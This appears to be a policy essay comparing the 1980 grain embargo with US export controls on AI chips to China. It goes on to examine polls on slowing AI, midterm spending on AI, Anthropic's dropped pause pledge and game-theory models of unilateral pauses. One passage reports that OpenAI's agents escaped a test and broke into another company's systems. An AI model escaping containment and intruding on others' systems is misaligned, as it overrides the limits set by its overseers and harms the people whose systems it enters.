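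The Soviet Union made up for about 15 of the 17 million tonnes of grain that Carter had blocked, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians*. It bought from other countries and cut its own exports to its Eastern European allies, which could still buy freely from the West. In *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*, Agriculture Department economist Zeimetz (1987) found little short-term effect on Soviet livestock and feed. In the longer term, she counts the embargo among several reasons the Soviets reconsidered their growing dependence on imported grain.

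The embargo hurt American farmers immediately. J.B. Penn, who headed the Agriculture Department's economic research in 1980, told Agri-Pulse, a farm news service, that the country already had surpluses, with "grain piling up in the street", and that prices "just tanked". The government took over exporters' cancelled contracts and bought corn and wheat from farmers, so taxpayers covered part of the loss.

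The lasting damage is harder to establish. Wheat exports did not peak until the 1981 crop year, according to farmdoc daily's *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo*, although farm groups blamed the embargo for a later decline in exports. One likely reason exports held up is that grain is much the same wherever it comes from, so when Argentina sold to Moscow, American exporters could supply Argentina's former customers. The loss was clearer in the Soviet market, where the American share fell sharply and, as Zeimetz found, stayed below its old level for years after the embargo ended.

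Ronald Reagan promised during the 1980 campaign to lift the embargo and did so in April 1981, although Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. He was more hostile to the Soviet Union than Carter, so a softer view of the Soviets cannot explain the decision. Farmers and international bankers had pressed for repeal, arguing that the embargo hurt American agriculture and the trade balance but not the Soviets. Argentina's grain sales to the Soviets made that argument persuasive, and farmers kept making it even though the government compensated them.

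### Acting before the allies

In August 2022 the government told Nvidia and AMD, the main American designers of AI chips, to limit their sales to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2022). Broad rules issued on 7 October required licences to sell China advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers and the machines used to make advanced chips, and restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories. The rules also covered some chips made abroad with American technology, so the United States could stop a factory in Taiwan from supplying a Chinese customer.

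The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gave the official reasons for the chip controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said that China used advanced chips for weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. An official also mentioned China's wish to lead the world in AI by 2030. Nobody quoted in the announcement warned that an AI system might escape human control.

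The bureau said that it had "briefed and consulted with" allies, but the allies did not adopt matching rules that day. *Commerce Department Rolls Out Measures to Strengthen Export Controls on China* (McAllister and Friedman 2022), a law firm's note to clients, describes the controls as unilateral. Acting alone was risky because the United States dominated the design of AI chips but shared the market for chipmaking machines with ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Those two firms could have taken over the sales to China that American toolmakers gave up, as Argentina replaced American grain sales to the Soviet Union.

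Both governments joined within a year. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's machines that September. The United States therefore bore the lost trade alone for about nine months before an ally joined, which is some encouragement for a president who thinks acting first on AI restraint might bring others in.

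### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to stay just within the American rules. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it now needed a licence for the H20 too.

Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the order and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it no longer needed, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. The lost sales over the two quarters came to about 12 per cent of the $89 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported or forecast for them. Its revenue in the quarter of the ban was still 69 per cent higher than a year earlier. AMD put its loss at about $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

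The administration reversed itself that summer. Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its Chinese H20 revenue in return for licences, according to Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business publication. By then Chinese authorities were asking whether the chips contained hidden controls, which Nvidia denied, and few Chinese orders followed.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee (JD Supra, 2026). He said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers" (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). The government collects the fee as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

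The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms that took effect on 15 January. Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would refuse a licence for such chips, and they now judge each application separately. The seller must certify that:

- exports will not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity needed for American customers;
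- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote use;
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips before export.

These conditions protect American supply and limit China's military use of the chips. A Chinese developer could meet all of them and still use its H200s to train a dangerous system.

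China then became the obstacle. Washington licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). When Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s in August, it made them keep most of the chips Washington allowed them, thought to be up to 100,000 each, outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter (Financial Express 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

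The table combines figures from Nvidia, Caixin Global, Financial Express and software company VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call.

| Nvidia's quarter ending | Sales to China of the chips in dispute | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s | Licence needed from 9 April |
| July 2025 | No H20 shipments | Licence needed, then promised |
| October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | Licences for 15 per cent of revenue |
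| October 2026 | $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips | Case-by-case licences, 25 per cent tariff |
| From mid-November 2026 | None planned | The same, with new limits on remote access |

The last row reflects Nvidia's announcement on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason. American licences had remained available.

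### Will Huawei sell if Nvidia does not?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the backfill argument for years. He said in May 2025 that China would soon be a $50 billion market for AI chips, that losing it would be a "tremendous loss", and that shutting American firms out would help competitors such as Huawei. Later that month he called export control "a failure". By then, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent since President Biden took office (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, Huang puts the share at zero and says the policy has "largely backfired". The share has fallen, but the October 2026 sales show that zero was an exaggeration.

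Huang's figures show that American firms lost sales, but not that China got as much computing power as it would have had without the controls. If Chinese developers replaced a million Nvidia chips with half a million weaker ones from Huawei, Nvidia would have lost its market and the controls would still have slowed China. A tonne of Argentine grain fed as many cattle as a tonne from Kansas, but chips differ in quality, and Huawei's factories have trouble making good ones in large numbers without the Dutch and Japanese machines that China cannot buy.

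Chinese companies' efforts to get computing power abroad suggest that the controls still matter. Companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, rented time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. In November 2026, expecting Washington to restrict this, they hurried to secure capacity abroad, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). They would have had little reason to do so if they had enough good chips at home. But this rush does not show how many months the controls have set China back, and the renting also shows that companies had been avoiding much of the controls' effect.

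Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 also weakens Huang's case. The United States offered the chips, but China let in only a small number because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones. So looser American rules in 2026 would probably not have kept Huawei out of the market. Huang could answer that Beijing learned from the earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers, much as Moscow did from the grain embargo. That is plausible, though China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before 2022.

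For AI restraint, the risk that export controls leave China able to make its own chips is more serious than Nvidia's lost profit. Plans to license and track AI chips, such as the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, depend on dangerous projects needing chips from the United States and its allies. If China made enough good chips of its own, it could ignore such a scheme. Controls that slow China for five years and then leave it independent would gain time but give up a tool for later enforcement.

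### Congress tries to tie the president's hands

The Commerce Department can loosen chip controls without asking Congress, and many members of both parties wanted to change that. In 2025 Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, sponsored the Gain AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the annual defence authorisation act. Banks later told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the company had spent $5 million fighting the bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

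Supporters tried again in 2026 with several bills. In July they moved three of them into the defence legislation, and Beijing denounced the step as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

- The AI Overwatch Act, from Banks and the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the rules.
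- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sold abroad.
- The Match Act would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to tighten their limits on chipmaking machines for China.

A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of computing power, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

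A scandal gave the bills new momentum. In late October, news reports linked Huang to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips and was under American investigation over suspected smuggling to China. Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy triggers fresh US push* reports that she is suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and Beijing denies trying to spy on Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later with Trump's help.

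Four days after the resignation, the Commerce Department restricted remote access itself. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre that they know gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is roughly the combined power of 570 of the most powerful chips that the January rule lets Nvidia sell to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is based in the United States.

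On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills to the final defence package. Eastland reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, and that the bills had changed little. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign the package with almost anything in it, because he wanted more military spending and money for the Iran war. Opponents of that war were also using the package to advance their own measures.

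The AI Overwatch Act is less strict than it sounds. Trump already says he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the bill's ban on those sales would mostly stop him from changing his mind. The weaker H200 would apparently remain available for licensing. If the bill became law at the end of 2026 and the ban lasted only the minimum 18 months, it would end in mid-2028, before the next president took office.

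### Why the controls loosened

Nvidia's losses alone do not explain why Trump relaxed the controls, because the company was growing very quickly and ordinary Americans had no reason to notice that it was selling less to China. Unlike the farmers of 1981, who were numerous and spread over many states, Nvidia had one executive with unusual access to the president, Huang, who lobbied for months before the H200 decision. Officials then seem to have been keen to carry out the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

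Bargaining with Beijing also mattered. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the H20 reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American industry buys from China. That November the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. The H200 decision followed a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* says the two governments negotiated the licensing arrangement. But Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which would be odd if it had bargained hard for them. Lobbying is probably the better explanation for the H200 decision, and bargaining for the H20 reversal.

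Foreign supply seems to have served more as an argument for allowing chip sales to China than as a cause of the decision to allow them. Huawei's progress let Huang make a patriotic case for a policy that would have made his company money, and Kessler defended the H200 decision as strengthening "the American technology ecosystem". But no rival was about to sell China chips as good as Nvidia's in large numbers. This ranking of causes relies on timing and press reports, so later evidence could change it.

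The fees set a bad precedent for AI restraint. A chip that is too dangerous to sell to a Chinese laboratory is still too dangerous if the Treasury receives a quarter of the price. By accepting 15 and then 25 per cent, the administration showed foreign governments and companies that they could negotiate over American security controls. Exemptions from a control adopted to prevent a catastrophe would need to be much harder to buy.

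Still, the main controls have lasted more than four years and survived a change of president and party. They had an advantage over Carter's grain embargo because Nvidia could not make enough chips to satisfy its other customers, whereas farmers had more grain than they could sell when Carter blocked sales. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Colette Kress, then acting as chief executive, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because so many buyers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

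The United States has therefore accepted lost chip sales under unusually easy conditions, which AI restraint could end. A government that slowed AI development at home would reduce American demand for chips, so Nvidia could no longer sell to American laboratories what it withheld from China. Nvidia would then oppose export controls much more strongly, just when the slowdown made them most necessary. Opinion on slowing AI at home while China continues is a separate matter, but a slowdown and export controls would compete for the same political support.

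### Whether allies made the difference

Washington relaxed its limits on chips twice but made no similar deal over chipmaking machines, which Japan and the Netherlands had also restricted. This fits the idea that allied participation makes controls last. American toolmakers could not complain that ASML and Tokyo Electron were free to take all their Chinese customers, whereas American farmers could complain of losing sales to Argentina.

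The comparison is weak evidence, though. Toolmakers also lacked a chief executive as close to Trump as Huang, and China may have valued the machines so much that Washington would not trade them. Allied participation probably helped to limit how much foreign suppliers replaced American sales, but it would not have prevented the H200 decision, since no ally made a competing chip and Trump needed nobody's agreement to issue licences.

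Allied participation was also incomplete. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, and its engineers still service machines there. Congress kept the American restrictions in place rather than letting American toolmakers sell more, and it moved towards tighter limits on allied companies. The Match Act directs the administration to negotiate with allies for a period and then apply American controls to their companies anyway. An earlier version would have banned those companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but the version that Scott approved lets them apply for American permission.

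## Would Americans slow their own AI while other countries race ahead?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but the president has promised that nobody will slow it down. Chip controls are meant to leave China further behind, whereas a slowdown at home would let China gain ground without speeding up.

### The polls and their wording

A 2025 Gallup poll found the highest support for putting safety first (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Eighty per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans.

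The wording probably helped. People tend to favour keeping rules they assume already exist, and data security appeals to many who have never worried about superintelligence. The choice also did not mention that another country might overtake the United States.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026. In it, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. The question did not mention any drawback to slowing down.

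A week earlier, YouGov had surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that people wanted to slow AI but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Someone could consistently hold both views if China slowed down too, or if the United States were far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

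Few Americans believe that the United States is that far ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 12 per cent thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced, and a third were not sure. Many of the people in the CBS News survey must therefore have answered each question without considering what their answers implied together.

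Only one of these pollsters, Change Research, made people choose between strict rules and staying ahead of China. It surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April, and Swartz (2026) reports the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it on those terms. The article gives no percentages, so the majority could have been narrow.

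| Poll | What people judged | Is China or another rival in the question? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall for Gallup, 2025 | Keeping safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | No | 80% for, 9% for speed instead |
| Swartz for Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead may go to China | Yes | A majority for |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is that the US leads the world in AI | Only by implication | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat |
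| CBS News, September 2026 | Whether to slow or stop AI, and whether to outpace China | Yes, separately | Slow it, don't stop it, and stay ahead of China |
| Labow for AP-NORC, September 2026 | The speed of AI development | No | 64% too fast |

About three-quarters of Americans want their country to lead in AI, but many of them do not want it strongly. Gallup found that 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent rated American leadership at least 6 out of 10 for importance. In Pew's survey, 77 per cent gave one of the two positive answers about the importance of American leadership, but only 43 per cent called it extremely or very important.

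AP-NORC asked people to rate the importance of several goals for AI policy. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

Age may matter as much as party. In the Pew survey, 56 per cent of people aged 65 or over thought it highly important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 26 per cent of adults under 30. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so voters probably care more about leading in AI than adults as a whole do.

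### What happens when the questioner brings up China

An older poll shows how much support a slowdown could lose in an argument about China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allowed it. It then asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the question.

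| Preferred policy | Before considering China | After considering China |
|---|---|---|
| Limit AI development in the US | 66% | 50% |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |

The lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17. Most people who gave up on limits seem to have switched to supporting rapid development, since the undecided share hardly changed. But limits stayed well ahead even though respondents heard the best argument against a slowdown without a reply, and some may have guessed which answer the questioner wanted. In a real campaign, voters would hear both sides, and a president who supported a slowdown could answer that argument.

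The same poll shows why an agreement with Beijing might not reassure voters. Seventy-four per cent of respondents, including 66 per cent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. If a president slowed American AI under a treaty, many voters would believe that only America was slowing down, whether or not China was complying. Publishing inspection results might persuade some of them otherwise.

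### The question nobody put to voters

None of these pollsters asked whether the United States should slow down while other countries carried on. Change Research came closest, but it asked about stricter rules, which firms might obey without slowing much, and it presented losing the lead only as a possibility. That threat may also have meant little to many respondents, since 36 per cent of Americans think China is already ahead.

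A survey experiment could supply the missing evidence. Pollsters could describe a one-year halt on training more powerful AI systems to a large sample. A random third would read that China had agreed to halt too, another third that China was continuing, and the rest nothing about China. The difference in support between the first two groups would measure how much support depends on China, and the last group's answers would show what people assume about China when told nothing. Repeating the survey some months into a real slowdown would test whether support lasted.

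The reasons people give for wanting slower AI suggest that some support would last even if China didn't slow down. AP-NORC found that Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, worries about a stream of self-driving trucks on the interstate. A slowdown would protect his job for a while even if Chinese firms raced ahead. Since American workers would get most of the benefit, he would have little reason to resent other countries for free riding.

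A government could help truck drivers without slowing the most advanced AI, by restricting driverless trucks. Concern about jobs therefore supports rules on how companies use AI more directly than it supports a halt on building it. People who fear losing control of AI have a stronger reason to want a halt, and to insist that China join it.

### The government's answer

Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). SI stands for superintelligence, his administration's preferred name for all AI. He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved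 of his handling of AI and 31 per cent approved.

Trump's main domestic measure is a voluntary accord he signed with leading AI companies on 29 September. It calls for internal and external reviews, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Because the companies signed together, none has to pay for these reviews while the other signatories avoid the cost. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and its measures would not limit how powerful a system a company builds or how quickly it does so.

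Trump has also opened talks with China about the dangers of AI. In September, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected that, under the dialogue, the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

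Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the day of Trump's summit speech. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he also rules out AI acting autonomously in major military actions. The dispute over advanced chips continued, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

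These agreements cover the use of AI in war and the response to accidents, and they leave both countries free to build more powerful systems. They could still make a later slowdown easier. Officials who exchange testing methods would learn what the other side can measure, and an incident channel could give an American president evidence that Beijing took the danger seriously. Xi has called for international cooperation on AI and says China and the United States should keep it under human control. He has given up nothing for that position so far, but a president who wanted to slow down could ask him to act on it.

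### Money, the midterms and the new Congress

The gap between opinion and policy could have hurt Republicans badly in November. By then two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or a "major factor" in their vote. But in the AP Voter Poll, 74 per cent said the same of the war with Iran, and about nine in ten said it of the cost of living. Many of the 56 per cent may also have been thinking about a data centre near their home.

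Neither party clearly gained from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. A politician who proposed slowing AI in the United States alone would therefore invite attacks about China, with little sign of winning votes in return.

Two alliances of super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules and spent at least $54 million. Public First, with money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, as did 10 of Public First's 17.

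The first record looks better than it was because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races by late October. The original analysis, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), attributes the change of tactics to a bipartisan backlash.

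Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, after Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on her. Republicans were losing in many heavily Republican places that night, so her defeat is weak evidence about AI.

The industry had more effect in a Democratic primary. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to the issue. Other lawmakers could also conclude that if they write an AI law, groups will spend heavily against them.

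Public First's success would not slow AI development either. Its donors want stricter oversight of an industry that many of them work in or invest in, and NDTV Profit says both alliances promote AI. No similarly well-funded group campaigned for the United States to halt AI development, whether or not China did the same.

The House that meets in January 2027 will include two people who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Wiener's law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Rutinel's targets discrimination by automated systems. Both laws give companies more duties but don't stop them from building anything.

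The main dispute ahead is whether a single national law should override the states' rules, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Neither outcome would by itself slow AI development. Members of both parties had proposed regulations before the midterms, but none was likely to pass soon. Trump could veto any slowdown Congress passed, so its supporters would need to attach it to a bill he needed or wait for his successor.

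### A company that promised to pause

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, faced the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2023 it published a policy pledging to pause development of more powerful systems if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. The policy made an exception for emergencies in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

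After the change, the promise depended on how close Anthropic's competitors were. A company that pauses while level with or close behind a rival loses customers and researchers, and the rival may build the dangerous system anyway. Anthropic had built its reputation on caution, and few companies had stronger reasons to keep the promise. It made the promise when those losses were distant and withdrew it less than two and a half years later, after competition had grown much fiercer.

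That September, however, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns and postponed its plans to sell shares to the public, Pointer reports. This came after its own agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. A visible accident may therefore lead a company to accept a loss when a promise made years in advance does not. But OpenAI was holding back one product for an unspecified time, which is a far smaller loss than giving up the race.

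Companies are a harsh test of whether anyone will hold back alone, because they can lose their market within months, while the United States would remain rich and well armed if it fell behind in AI. But the government can bind all companies to the same rules, and no authority can do that for governments. By paying for a campaign for stricter rules, Anthropic is in effect asking for a law that would bind its rivals too. An American president who wanted China to join a slowdown would have to bargain for it.

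### How much time would a pause buy?

MIRI researchers want a worldwide halt, but they expect a pause by the United States alone to gain little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

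Scher and colleagues therefore propose a global agreement led by Washington and Beijing. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would watch the chips, and members could sanction or disrupt projects outside the agreement. They accept that the United States would give up its lead and that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

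Their six-month figure is an estimate of the American lead in 2025, so it will change as the lead does. It may also understate the delay. Following is usually easier than leading, because a follower can copy published methods and learn from its rival's products. Once a Chinese company caught up with the paused Americans, it would have to find its own way forward, perhaps more slowly than the Americans would have.

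Voters would not have time to tire of a six-month pause. The political test would come when a Chinese company caught up, because the president would then have to choose between resuming and falling behind. He could not pause again, since the lead that made the first pause acceptable would be gone. The pause would be worthwhile only if researchers could use those months to make AI safer, or diplomats to persuade China to join.

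### When would pausing alone be rational?

Roussel and Lauwaert, philosophers at KU Leuven, argue with five co-authors in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. They model a contest between two states, one of which may be ahead. Each state either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both states, but there is no such risk if a pausing state wins.

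Racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses. The size of the improvement depends on the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, which the model represents as σ. In the paper's main case, where this uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), racing multiplies a state's odds of beating a pausing rival by about 4.5.

The model counts a safe victory as 1. It counts a safe defeat as 0 if the winner takes everything. C is the cost of losing control on the same scale, so a C of 5 means that the catastrophe is five times as bad as a victory is good. When the rival races, a state should still pause if

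C ≥ (s × W ÷ (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), W is the size of the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes everything), and L is the state's chance of losing if both sides behave alike. B is (1 − s) ÷ σ, or 1.5. For two evenly matched states, L is 0.5 and the formula gives about 8.9. The table also gives results for a state with an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides behave alike, and for its rival.

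| Position of the state | C needed to pause if the rival also pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Well ahead | 0 (it always pauses) | 1.4 |
| Well behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A state that is well ahead should pause alone even if it thinks losing control would be only somewhat worse than victory would be good. Its rival would keep racing unless it thought losing control would be more than 3.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues call the situation between these thresholds "Subversion", because the leader is careful and the laggard uses the opportunity to catch up. When the states are level and this ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do whatever the other does, so even without any resentment of free riders, it will pause only if it trusts the other to pause.

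Anyone who thinks losing control would mean human extinction would put C far above 16, and in the model every state would then do best to pause, whatever its rival did. The disagreement would be over how likely the disaster is and whether pausing prevents it.

The case for pausing alone depends on the pausing state still having a chance of winning. In the model, that chance is about 18 per cent against an equal rival that races and 62 per cent if the pausing state was well ahead. If a pausing state was certain to lose, the rival's victory would carry the same 15 per cent risk, so the pausing state would give up its chance of winning without making anyone safer, and no value of C would justify that. The model therefore supports slowing down for extra safety work much better than it supports stopping for years while a rival overtakes.

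In the model, the contest also ends as soon as one state succeeds, though Roussel and colleagues admit that the loser might still build its own system. If each project adds its own danger, stopping the American one would reduce total risk even if China won, making a pause more attractive than the formula implies. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

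American voters do not seem to follow the model's logic. In the model, the case for pausing is strongest for a country that is ahead. Yet Pew found that Democrats, who are more likely than Republicans to think AI is moving too fast, were also more likely to think China was leading, by 43 per cent to 30. Telling voters that the United States is ahead could make a slowdown easier to accept, if they believed it, but politicians who want more spending on AI have an incentive to warn that China is about to win.

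Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single decision-maker, though they cite American elections as a reason to doubt this assumption. A party may prefer a policy that helps it win the next vote to one that helps the country over ten years. A pause would slow the economy before an election, and voters would never see the disaster it prevented.

### Would a pause persuade China to follow?

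*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and it recommends that the United States take some safety measures alone as well as seek joint ones. If China is not yet set on racing, an American slowdown might remove its main reason to hurry. Critics of a pause point to Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Wu does not speak for the Chinese government, though it has not stopped him.

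A pause might also show Beijing that the United States wants to avoid a race. International relations scholars call an action a costly signal if a government that was bluffing would lose too much by taking it. Any government can say it wants to avoid a race, but one secretly set on winning would be reluctant to give up months of progress.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine such signals for a different purpose. They define restraint as a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, even if it could. The promise is meant to make rivals less likely to attack first out of fear. The difficulties they identify would also affect a pause, though they don't propose one.

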